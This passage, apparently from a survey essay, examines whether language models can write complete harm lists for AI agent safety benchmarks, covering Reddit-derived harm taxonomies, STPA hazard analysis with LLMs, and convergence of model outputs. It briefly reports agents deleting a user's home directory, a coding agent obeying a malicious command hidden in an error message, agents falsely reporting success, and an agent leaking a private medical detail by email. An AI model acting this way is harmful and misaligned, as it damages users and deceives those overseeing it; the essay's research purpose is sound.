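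The third premise is false for a growing number of systems. The generator in *SSP-Bench* (2026) bases its safety prompts on real incident reports. *RiskRAG* (2025) generates risk reports from recorded incidents and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. ForesightSafety-SAGE gives its generator seven expert scenarios for each subcategory.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) went furthest in this direction in *Move Fast and Mend Things*. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, which left roughly 575,000 about AI harms. The model extracted short concepts from summaries of the posts, merged similar ones, and organised the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. They gave it no existing list of harms, although it may well have learned some in training.

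Two researchers then compared the Reddit list with the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from published frameworks. The list fully covered 13 categories, partly covered 8 and missed 3. The missing categories included the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. The posts did mention the topics that were missing or only partly covered, but too rarely for them to become separate items on the list. So even when a list is based on evidence, a method that keeps the most common items will drop a rare harm that the source mentions.

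The Reddit list also had harms that the MIT categories lack, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Some of the posts were about agents. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. In another case, a coding agent hit an installation error and ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which gave an attacker access to the computer. Other users described agents that reported success when a task had failed. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, so it has its own bias. A benchmark builder could still turn these posts into test cases without relying on a model to think of them.

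On the fourth premise, human review could fill some gaps, but the reviewers in Agent-SafetyBench and LPS-Bench only had to check existing cases. The argument is strongest against a benchmark like SIRAJ, which reports no such review.

### Model-written impacts compared with the news

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) tests the objection more directly by comparing the harms that models name with those that newspapers report. It draws on 91,930 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023 by 266 outlets in 30 countries. American and Indian outlets supplied nearly two-thirds of the articles. About a fifth of the articles mentioned negative impacts. For each of these, GPT-3.5 wrote a neutral description of the technology and summarised the impacts, which produced 37,689 description–impact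 pairs.

The researchers kept 514 pairs for testing and had four models write one negative impact for each description. Two of the models, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, were instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. The researchers gave them the description and asked for a single impact in one sentence. The other two, GPT-3 and the basic version of Mistral-7B, were first trained further (fine-tuned) on 32,035 of the news pairs.

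To compare the results, the researchers divided the news impacts into ten topics with a program that groups similar texts, and named the topics themselves. They then sorted the models' answers into the same topics by hand. The table gives the percentage of impacts in each topic.

| Category | News test set | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
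| Societal impacts | 42.0 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Privacy | 16.5 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| Economic impacts | 9.9 | 24.5 | 33.5 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 7.2 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| AI governance | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Miscellaneous | 6.4 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Physical and digital harms | 5.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Security | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
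| AI-generated content | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

GPT-4 listed no impacts in two of the ten categories, AI-generated content (mostly the difficulty of detecting fakes) and the safety of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Mistral-7B-Instruct listed none in AI-generated content or AI governance, which covers problems such as a lack of accountability. Both fine-tuned models listed at least one impact in every category.

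GPT-4's answers have small gaps. The two missing categories make up 3.1% of the news test set, or 16 of 514 impacts. Even if GPT-4 named one of these categories in 0.6% of its answers on average, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of 514 answers did. Each model could also write only one sentence per description and was not shown the missing categories. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a harm that GPT-4 could not generate from one that it was unlikely to include in such a short answer. The way the categories were divided may also have contributed to the gaps, since deepfakes came up prominently under societal impacts.

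The shifts in emphasis are larger. Economic impacts appeared two and a half times as often in GPT-4's output as in the news, and governance problems about a ninth as often. If a builder asked GPT-4 for a few harms per technology, many of them would be job losses. Allaham and Diakopoulos also measured how unevenly the impacts were spread over the categories, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a perfectly even spread. It was 0.51 for the news, 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.58 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.44 for the fine-tuned GPT-3 and 0.50 for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B. They call these differences minor.

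The fine-tuned models also had a considerable advantage, because they had trained on the same collection of articles that set the standard. Their results show that training on a source brings a model's list closer to that source, but not that the list is more complete in general. The training had a drawback too. About 15% of the answers from GPT-3 and 9% of those from the fine-tuned Mistral-7B were not negative impacts, whereas all of GPT-4's answers were.

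News coverage is a selective standard for judging a model's list. Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that their news categories did not include alienation or loss of agency, which researchers have written about. A model that named either harm would have received no credit for it.

All four models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models that reason before answering might well do better, given what Calderon and colleagues found about recall. The experiment also differs from most agent benchmarks because it tested whether models would cover ten broad categories, whereas in those benchmarks people have already fixed the categories. A model could name something in all ten and still leave out most of the specific harms within them.

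### Gaps in human lists

People leave things out too, so a gap in a model's list is a reason to prefer human authors only if they would have done better. For example, in the 2025 study of news from 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues started with a taxonomy of AI risks drawn from 8 government and 16 company policies. To sort 1,060 impacts from the news, they had to add 16 missing categories, including over-reliance on AI, disruption of services and environmental damage.

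In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks described by developers and researchers with recorded harms. For developers, they found 37,401 mentions of risks in about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. For researchers, they used 967 risks from the MIT repository. The recorded harms were 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, mostly from the news. GPT-4o sorted most of the material into seven categories. These are the percentage shares for five of them.

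| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |

Most of the developers' mentions fell into two categories, discrimination and toxicity (44%) and technical failures (37%). These categories account for 27% and 24% of the incidents, so the developers were worrying about real problems. But they wrote little about malicious use, which includes fraud and scams.

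Rao and colleagues call malicious use and misinformation "blind spots" because their shares were low, but developers as a group did not omit either harm. Even 4% of 37,401 mentions is about 1,500, though many individual model cards did not name malicious use. Because 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others, copies of a popular model card could also raise a category's share without anyone having thought about the risk again.

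The incidents are not a neutral standard either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares company disclosures with 1,901 incidents, warns that incident databases depend on media coverage, miss unreported cases and overrepresent incidents involving large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms, such as rising inequality, are seldom reported as dated events, so researchers may be right to give them more attention than they get in the incident record. The dependence on media coverage is also a reason not to count the incident database and the news study by Allaham and Diakopoulos as independent standards, since both will miss any harm that journalists never hear about.

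### Do models and people miss the same harms?

If human and model lists both have gaps, the value of adding a model depends on how much the gaps overlap. Suppose experts miss 30% of the relevant harms and a model misses 40%. If the omissions are independent, 12% of the harms will be missing from both lists. If the model misses everything the experts miss, 30% will still be missing.

There is little direct evidence that models suggest harms researchers have not already considered. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked GPT-4 and their fine-tuned Mistral-7B to each list five negative impacts of the researchers' own work. The suggestions were either points the researchers had already considered or plausible new ones. GPT-4, for example, suggested that people might lose trust in public policy if they knew AI had helped shape it. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the researchers judged the suggestions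 themselves.

The Reddit study is larger and shows that two lists can each contain harms the other lacks. However, the difference may come mostly from their sources. Reddit users describe everyday trouble, while the frameworks behind the MIT repository deal more with society as a whole. Human readers with enough time might have compiled much the same list from the posts.

Limited evidence also suggests that models emphasize some of the same harms as researchers. GPT-4 gave economic and privacy harms more weight than they received in the news, and researchers gave socioeconomic and privacy harms more weight than they had in the incident record. The similarity would make sense if models learned about AI risk partly from researchers' writing. But the two studies define their categories differently and use different standards, so it could be a coincidence. If it is real, a model would add more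 to developers' lists, which are mostly technical, than to those of the safety researchers who build most agent benchmarks.

A proper test would have experts and a model separately write lists for the same agent, then check both lists against harms from a third source. None of these studies did this for agents. A closer comparison comes from engineering hazard analysis, where trained people have long written such lists.

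## What engineering hazard analysis shows about models as analysts

Engineers who build brakes, aircraft and medical devices have to list what could go wrong before anyone uses the product. Since 2023, several research teams have given part of this task to language models and checked the results. Four of these studies use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at MIT and widely used in aviation and for self-driving cars. STPA breaks the analysis into small steps, so it is easier to see where a model leaves something out.

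### From losses to unsafe control actions

STPA starts from the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the rental cars during the crossing, so they could not drive off in port and blocked the ferries until tow trucks came. Similarly, an agent can cause harm even if each of its tools works correctly.

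The analysis has four steps. In the first, analysts choose the losses they want to prevent, such as injury or leaked information, and identify the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that designers can control and that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not, because it lies outside the system's boundary.

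Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, to which part of the system, and what information comes back. Each command is a control action. In the third step, they go through the control actions one at a time and ask how each could be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four guide phrases for this:

- not providing the action causes a hazard
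- providing the action causes a hazard
- the action comes too early, too late or out of order
- the action stops too soon or lasts too long

The answers are called unsafe control actions. In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not work.

An unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of problem, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller (controller) provides (type) the brake command (action) during a normal takeoff (context), so the aircraft fails to gain enough speed (hazard). The context is essential because engineers would never include a command that was always dangerous.

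The guide phrases keep analysts from writing down only what first occurs to them. 向山 (2025), in a note for the Japanese industry association JASA, warns that people who think of scenarios just by looking at the diagram may take a skewed view or leave large gaps. The template partly protects against this, but people still choose the losses and draw the diagram. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company. They expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. A model therefore cannot be graded against a single correct human list.

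### Three tools and twelve slots

Suppose an agent in an accounts office has three tools. One sends email, one deletes files and can clear whole folders, and one transfers money and can set up monthly payments. Pairing each of the three actions with each of the four guide phrases gives twelve slots.

| Action | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or lasts too long |
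|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Nobody hears that a supplier's account number has changed | A reply to a forged address contains private contract terms | The agent tells a supplier it has paid before the bank accepts the payment | Not applicable, because a single message has no duration |
| Delete file | A working copy of the payroll stays in a shared folder | The agent deletes the only signed copy of a contract | The agent deletes an invoice before the time for disputing it has passed | A clear-out of old folders continues into this year's records |
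| Transfer money | A tax bill goes unpaid past its deadline | The agent pays a forged account | The agent pays for goods before anyone has checked the delivery | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends |

Free brainstorming would probably miss the harm an agent can cause by failing to delete a file. For example, a manager asks for the total salary cost of each department. The agent saves a copy of the payroll in a shared folder, adds up the figures and emails the correct totals to the manager, but leaves the copy in the folder. It has deleted nothing by mistake and told nobody anything they shouldn't know, but everyone in the office can now open the file and read their colleagues' salaries. People who think about the dangers of a delete tool are likely to think of lost files. The first guide phrase makes them consider files that should have been deleted but weren't.

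This entry is easy to turn into a test case, which needs a payroll file, a shared folder and a rule that checks whether the copy is still there when the agent finishes. The general idea is not new, since the failure modes in Agent-SafetyBench already include not calling a tool that the situation requires. The slot adds a prompt to apply that idea to this particular tool.

The table treats the agent as the only controller. If a bookkeeper has to approve large payments, that approval is a fourth control action with four slots of its own. One entry might be that the bookkeeper, after forty similar requests that day, approves a payment without reading it. An analyst who left the bookkeeper out of the diagram would have no slot for this error.

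The number of slots grows quickly. The 123 tools that SIRAJ borrowed from Agent-SafetyBench would need 492 slots, even if each tool had only one action. Filling them in would be tedious for a person, but a model can do it quickly, which makes the method attractive to automate.

### Judging one slot at a time

The earliest of the four studies, Diemert and Weber's *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), tested whether a model could judge a slot that people had already defined. The researchers described a water heater to ChatGPT in three versions of increasing complexity and asked 78 yes-or-no questions, such as whether turning on the heater too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90°C. Both researchers were experienced in STPA. They marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect, working separately before discussing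 their differences.

Of the 78 answers, 50 (64%) contained something useful. Just over a third of all the words were useful and about a quarter were incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 17% for the second and 36% for the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT correctly wrote that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but wrongly added that the valve has no effect on the temperature of the outgoing water. The answer left out the cooling effect of the incoming water.

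This is mainly a test of recognition, in the terms of the previous section. The researchers supplied the action, the guide phrase and the hazard, so the results can't show which hazards ChatGPT would have left off its own list. They also told it that there were no other dangerous events. In preliminary trials without that sentence, ChatGPT mentioned other dangers, such as the water freezing in the tank. A benchmark builder who restricts a generator to a fixed set of risk categories could suppress good suggestions in the same way.

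### Listing hazards without slots

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring omissions. They compared ChatGPT's lists with published human analyses of two systems, a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They tried three ways of working:

1. They asked once for the whole analysis.
2. They took ChatGPT through the steps one by one, without examining its answers.
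3. Experts examined each answer and used it to write the next question.

Given a single request, ChatGPT named four problems with the emergency brake: a sensor fails to detect an obstacle, the software misclassifies it, the decision comes late, or the brakes fail to activate. Qi and colleagues matched these to two entries in the human analysis, a missing brake command and a late one. The human analysis also included braking when there is no risk of a collision and braking for too long or too short a time. ChatGPT missed both of these harms that a working brake can cause, although they follow directly from the second and fourth guide phrases.

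The second and third ways of working both produced everything in the human lists and added new entries, and the third added the most. The second is better evidence about the model, because the experts contributed their own knowledge to the third. But the human analysis had only four entries for the brake command, so finding all four and adding others doesn't show that a model would match a team of engineers working on a new car.

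Another experiment tested how the wording of the request affected the results. For each of 38 control actions in the electricity system, the researchers compared a plain question, a general-purpose prompt that asked ChatGPT to act as a safety expert, and an STPA prompt that spelled out the guide phrases and the parts of an entry. The STPA prompt raised the share of correct entries by about 9 percentage points over the plain question. But it produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct entries per action than the general-purpose prompt, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

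Naming the guide phrases in a prompt may make a list more accurate but less complete. Qi and colleagues suspect that the narrower prompt made ChatGPT more conservative. A benchmark builder could first ask for a list without the guide phrases, then use them to look for missing harms.

### Tying each entry to an action

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) got much better grades with a newer model, GPT-4o, in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They gave it a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes from the handbook by Leveson and Thomas, along with lists of losses and hazards and some examples. It then wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators who knew STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

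The hazard list also contained items from the handbook's other examples, including a satellite and a nuclear plant. Each unsafe control action had to name a command in the diagram, and all 50 were about the wheel brakes. The loss scenarios had no such requirement, and 22 of the 50 referred to hazards from other systems. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data.

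The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, so the 98% success rate is a poor guide to how much the scenarios would help someone analysing wheel brakes. Human reviewers of a benchmark could make a similar mistake by approving a test case that is sensible but does not belong to the category it is supposed to test.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked the model which hazards could lead to which losses in five of the handbook's examples. Its answers matched the handbook on 66 of 75 pairs, and in the other nine, the model added a link that the handbook lacks. Some of these look like omissions by the experts who wrote the handbook, which is the standard guide to the method. In the radiation therapy example, the handbook does not connect the needless exposure of a non-patient with physical injury to a patient or non-patient.

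GPT-4o may have seen the handbook in training, since it is public. The study also doesn't report how many of the handbook's unsafe control actions were among the model's 50, so its success rates don't measure how many the model missed.

### When a program creates the slots

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system in which an ordinary program, rather than the model, chooses the slots to be filled. A person first writes a short description of the device and its possible control actions, and a model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The program then creates one slot for every combination of controller, action and guide phrase. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why the combination doesn't apply, so it can't skip unnecessary braking, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

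The researchers ran five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 entries per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Since every action gets four slots, GPT-4o must have worked with about 11 actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 with about 46. Much of the difference therefore arose when the models drew the control structure, before the program created any slots. Some of the extra actions may be needless subdivisions, so the longer list isn't necessarily four times as good. But if a model leaves a real action out of the structure, the program creates no slots for it, and readers can't tell from the finished table that it is missing.

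The description a person gives the system also affects the analysis. Tetteh and colleagues had the system analyse itself, using descriptions of different lengths. The shortest left out the component that compares the answers of different models, and the resulting analysis contained no hazard about that comparison.

Models can sometimes go beyond the description they are given. Of the systems in the four studies, a code-review assistant was the closest to an agent. Its description did not mention prompt injection, but the analysis included a requirement to treat code from outside contributors as untrusted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's instructions contained a general rule about prompt injection.

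A model that fills every slot may also fill some of them badly. In the system's analysis of itself, Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots and marked none as not applicable. A quarter of those slots, 39, concerned actions that stop too soon or last too long. Leveson and Thomas restrict that guide phrase to continuous actions, but some of the actions here look like single commands, such as overriding a block on exporting a report, so some of the 39 entries are probably padding. The opposite error occurred when DeepSeek-V3 gave eight unreadable answers. The program recorded those slots as not applicable, with a note of the failure, although no one had checked them for hazards.

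One entry per slot may be too few. In the wheel-brake example, Leveson and Thomas list three hazards under "providing the action": braking during takeoff, braking too weakly on landing and braking unevenly. A model could fill that slot with the first and omit the other two.

The system can also run the same description through other models and show an engineer where their results differ, which could expose a hazard that only one model missed. But the entries are difficult to match. An early version reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The current version matches entries by shared words and finds far fewer matches than a comparison by meaning. Even a perfect comparison would not reveal a hazard that every model missed.

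Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers score the analyses, and they did not compare the slots with a free-form list from the same model. The case for the slots therefore depends mostly on the design and the two entries that ChatGPT missed in the 2023 braking study.

### From a brake to an agent

Hazards are harder to list for an agent that sends email than for an emergency brake. The brake has a small set of commands, which can vary in strength, timing and duration, and its makers know them all before they sell the car. An email can contain any text and go to anyone, so the single entry "sending the email causes a hazard" covers every harmful message an agent could write. Harm from an email is also harder to define. Water above 90°C is too hot for anyone using the tap, but a sentence that is harmless in a message to one person may reveal a secret to another.

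Harm can also come from a combination of tool calls. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and gives the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. The agent was supposed to read the calendar, move the meeting and tell the colleagues. The harm came from including a private detail from the calendar in the email.

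STPA can handle this case, because the context of an unsafe control action may include earlier actions. The email slot does not mention the calendar, though, so the analyst has to think of the connection. Doshi and colleagues start from what each person affected by the agent values. The user wants privacy and the user's colleagues want prompt notice of changes, so there are two losses to prevent. Doshi and colleagues then write rules about which data may enter an email and which call must follow another. Cases like this one raise the question, discussed later, of how to enumerate sequences of tool calls.

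Some agents have a tool that runs any code they write. This tool would count as one action with four slots in the table, although an agent could use it to delete files, send messages and move money. A user may also connect new tools after the analysis is finished. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with a narrow task because they think precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.

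A benchmark avoids part of this problem because each test case has a fixed set of tools. A builder can go through them one by one and be sure of having considered every action at least once. But the resulting list covers only the tools in the test, and the same agent may have quite different tools in deployment.

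## Whether models settle on familiar risks

Slots make a model consider every tool, but the model still chooses what to write in each one. For a tool that transfers money, it may write "the agent pays a forged account" every time. The second objection to model-written tests is that this happens on a large scale, so that a benchmark with 2,000 test cases might contain only a few dozen harms. The objection combines three claims:

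- One model repeats itself when someone asks it again.
- Different models give the same answers as each other.
- The answers they share are textbook cases that researchers already know.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested how three base models completed a metaphor about time. Base models have learned to continue text but have had no training as assistants. The prompt began in the style of an assistant's reply. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 in 76%. Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 each made mostly one comparison, but the two comparisons differed, and both are clichés.

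A benchmark builder can expect a second model to widen the list if each model repeats itself but not the others, and to add little if the models list the same harms. If those shared harms are textbook cases, the builder should look elsewhere for the missing ones, for example by asking people who do the job that the agent will do.

### Counting the different harms

Suppose a model writes 100 test cases for an agent that handles invoices. The agent pays a forged account in 70 of them, pays a bill twice in 10, leaks contract terms in 10 and misses a deadline in 10. The set contains four harms, but an agent's score will depend mostly on how it deals with forged accounts. The effective number of categories takes this into account:

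*N* = exp(*H*), where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of category *i*, and *H* is the Shannon entropy, which grows as the shares become more even. The share of 0.7 adds 0.250 to *H* and each share of 0.1 adds 0.230, so *H* is 0.940 and *N* is about 2.6. The 100 cases are about as varied as a set with 2.6 equally common harms. *N* would be 4 if the four harms were equally common, and 1 if all 100 cases had the same harm.

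Equal quotas can make a benchmark look more varied than it is. Agent-SafetyBench has 250 test cases in each of its eight categories, so its effective number of categories is 8, the highest possible. It would still be 8 if all 250 cases of property loss involved the same deleted file. To detect this kind of repetition, a researcher has to count the harms inside each category. With equal quotas, and no harm in more than one category, the effective number of harms is

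8 × exp(average entropy within a category)

If every category had the same 70–10–10–10 split as the invoice cases, the result would be 8 × 2.56, or about 20. If every category had 25 equally common harms, it would be 200. The published table of eight equal categories could be the same for both benchmarks.

Li and colleagues warn that a risk category can look well covered even when the tests for it are narrow. For example, seven of the 40 agent benchmarks in their catalogue touch on robustness, but none is mainly designed to test how one error leads to others in a long plan, or whether an agent behaves the same way when a user rewords a request.

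To calculate an effective number, someone has to decide which cases count as the same harm, which is slow for thousands of cases. Most studies of convergence use embeddings instead. A program turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 for near-copies and usually close to 0 for unrelated texts. Researchers average this similarity over all pairs to get one figure for the set.

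This figure is quick to compute, but it also reflects topic, style and format. A test case about a forged invoice and one about a double payment test different things, but they would probably score as similar because both mention invoices and payments.

### The "artificial hivemind"

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement for a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

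The researchers also asked for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two clusters on a two-dimensional map, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in September in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Their main complaint is that Jiang and colleagues gave only one reference point for judging whether a similarity is high, the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that, because answers to different requests, such as a metaphor about time and an advertisement for a phone case, have almost nothing in common. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues themselves call the figure a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

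For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the answers by idea in two ways. When a language model did the sorting, the median similarity of these pairs was 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. When a clustering program did it, the median was 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models therefore converge, but much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same request.

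Schaeffer and colleagues then collected 750 time metaphors from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Many other comparisons were rare, and 23 of them together appeared in only 6% of the answers. The models did agree on one dominant answer, although the picture of two clusters was wrong. Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried.

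The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 for all 750 answers, but 1.9 for the 617 that gave only one metaphor. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 never appeared in a single-metaphor answer. If the same pattern holds for harms, a builder who asks for one harm at a time and keeps every answer will get mostly duplicates, and could get many more distinct harms from the same models by asking for lists and removing the duplicates. But most of the long answers came from five of the 15 models, so the choice of model may matter as much as the format.

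The researchers also tried five rewordings of the request, and all five raised diversity on most embedding measures. One told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, which more than tripled one of those measures. Another asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

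However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as large a share of the answers. The small rise in ideas is a problem for harm lists, because a more colourful description of a forged invoice tests nothing new. A builder who tries such prompts should count the distinct harms in the results rather than rely on the embedding score.

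### Whether people agree as much

Jiang and colleagues did not ask people the questions they asked the models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also choose that comparison often. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that without human answers, nobody can tell whether the models have lost variety or have learned what people usually write.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) published a partial answer in October, in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the prompts had at least three human answers. The researchers then collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

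| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Using different models closes a little over half of the gap between one model and a group of people on this measure. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. These results support the first and second claims, although about three human answers per prompt is a small baseline.

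The models' answers were also four times as long as the human ones. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, answers from one model were still more alike than answers from different people. They did not repeat this check for the comparison between models. But Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, found the same pattern on standard creativity tests, and it held after they controlled for response structure.

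Newer models seem at least as similar to each other as older ones. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared models that different companies released at around the same time, using cosine distance (1 minus the similarity). When models were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each list of unusual uses counted as one text, so part of the larger drop could come from models formatting their lists more alike.

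Volunteers from around the world are also a harder standard for a model to match than the realistic alternative, a team of perhaps five or ten researchers who have probably read many of the same papers. People with similar jobs can settle on familiar risks too, as developers did with bias in the model cards that Rao and colleagues studied. A small team might well produce a narrower list than the volunteers' answers suggest.

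### Why the typical answer wins

One explanation is that people reward it. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, developers usually train it on human ratings of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. They describe a rating as

rating = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under a base model) + noise

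If α is zero, the typicality of the text makes no difference to raters. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so the raters favoured typical text.

They then worked out what training on such ratings should do. Among answers of equal true quality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. The setting β controls how closely the trained model has to stay to the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already the most common. Suppose that four harms are equally good answers and that γ is 3:

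| Harm | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a forged account | 40% | 64% |
| Pays a bill twice | 30% | 27% |
| Leaks contract terms | 20% | 8% |
| Misses a deadline | 10% | 1% |

The effective number of harms falls from 3.6 to 2.4, even though the raters never judged a missed deadline a worse answer. This would also help explain why the shared answers tend to be textbook cases. If several companies' models learned from similar text, the same familiar harms would become more common in all of their answers.

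Fortier and colleagues think the problem starts earlier. They measured four models after each stage of training and found that answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. The later stages, including training on preferences, made the answers only slightly more alike.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on just under a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt that comparison, and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Its answer changed only when the training data contained five to seven copies of the sandwich example. They conclude that early training brings out and can strengthen preferences a model already has, but does not easily create new ones.

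The two explanations are partly compatible, since γ can only strengthen favourites that already exist. They differ on how much preference training adds, and that amount may vary between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that versions of Olmo 3 trained with the same methods but different data differed in output diversity. A benchmark builder therefore can't use the training methods a developer names to predict how repetitive a generator will be.

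The builder can change the request, though. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the writing produced by a direct request. For an agent, the builder might ask for five harms, including some unlikely ones, with the probability of each. The method's main tests were on creative writing, simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and synthetic training data, so its effect on harm lists is unknown.

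### Risk lists for a companion chatbot

Metaphors and mottos are very different from agent harms. The closest evidence comes from *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), which studied risk lists for a companion chatbot. In eight workshops, 45 AI practitioners, including developers, researchers and students, named 244 distinct risks without a list to start from. Language models also listed risks for the same chatbot, using several methods. The simplest was to ask one model for an expert's list. In the most elaborate, models played people with a stake in the chatbot, such as parents and policy makers, and passed their ideas along a network.

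Only 108 of the 244 risks that practitioners named, or 44%, matched a risk on any of the models' lists. This figure doesn't measure how many of the models' risks the practitioners missed.

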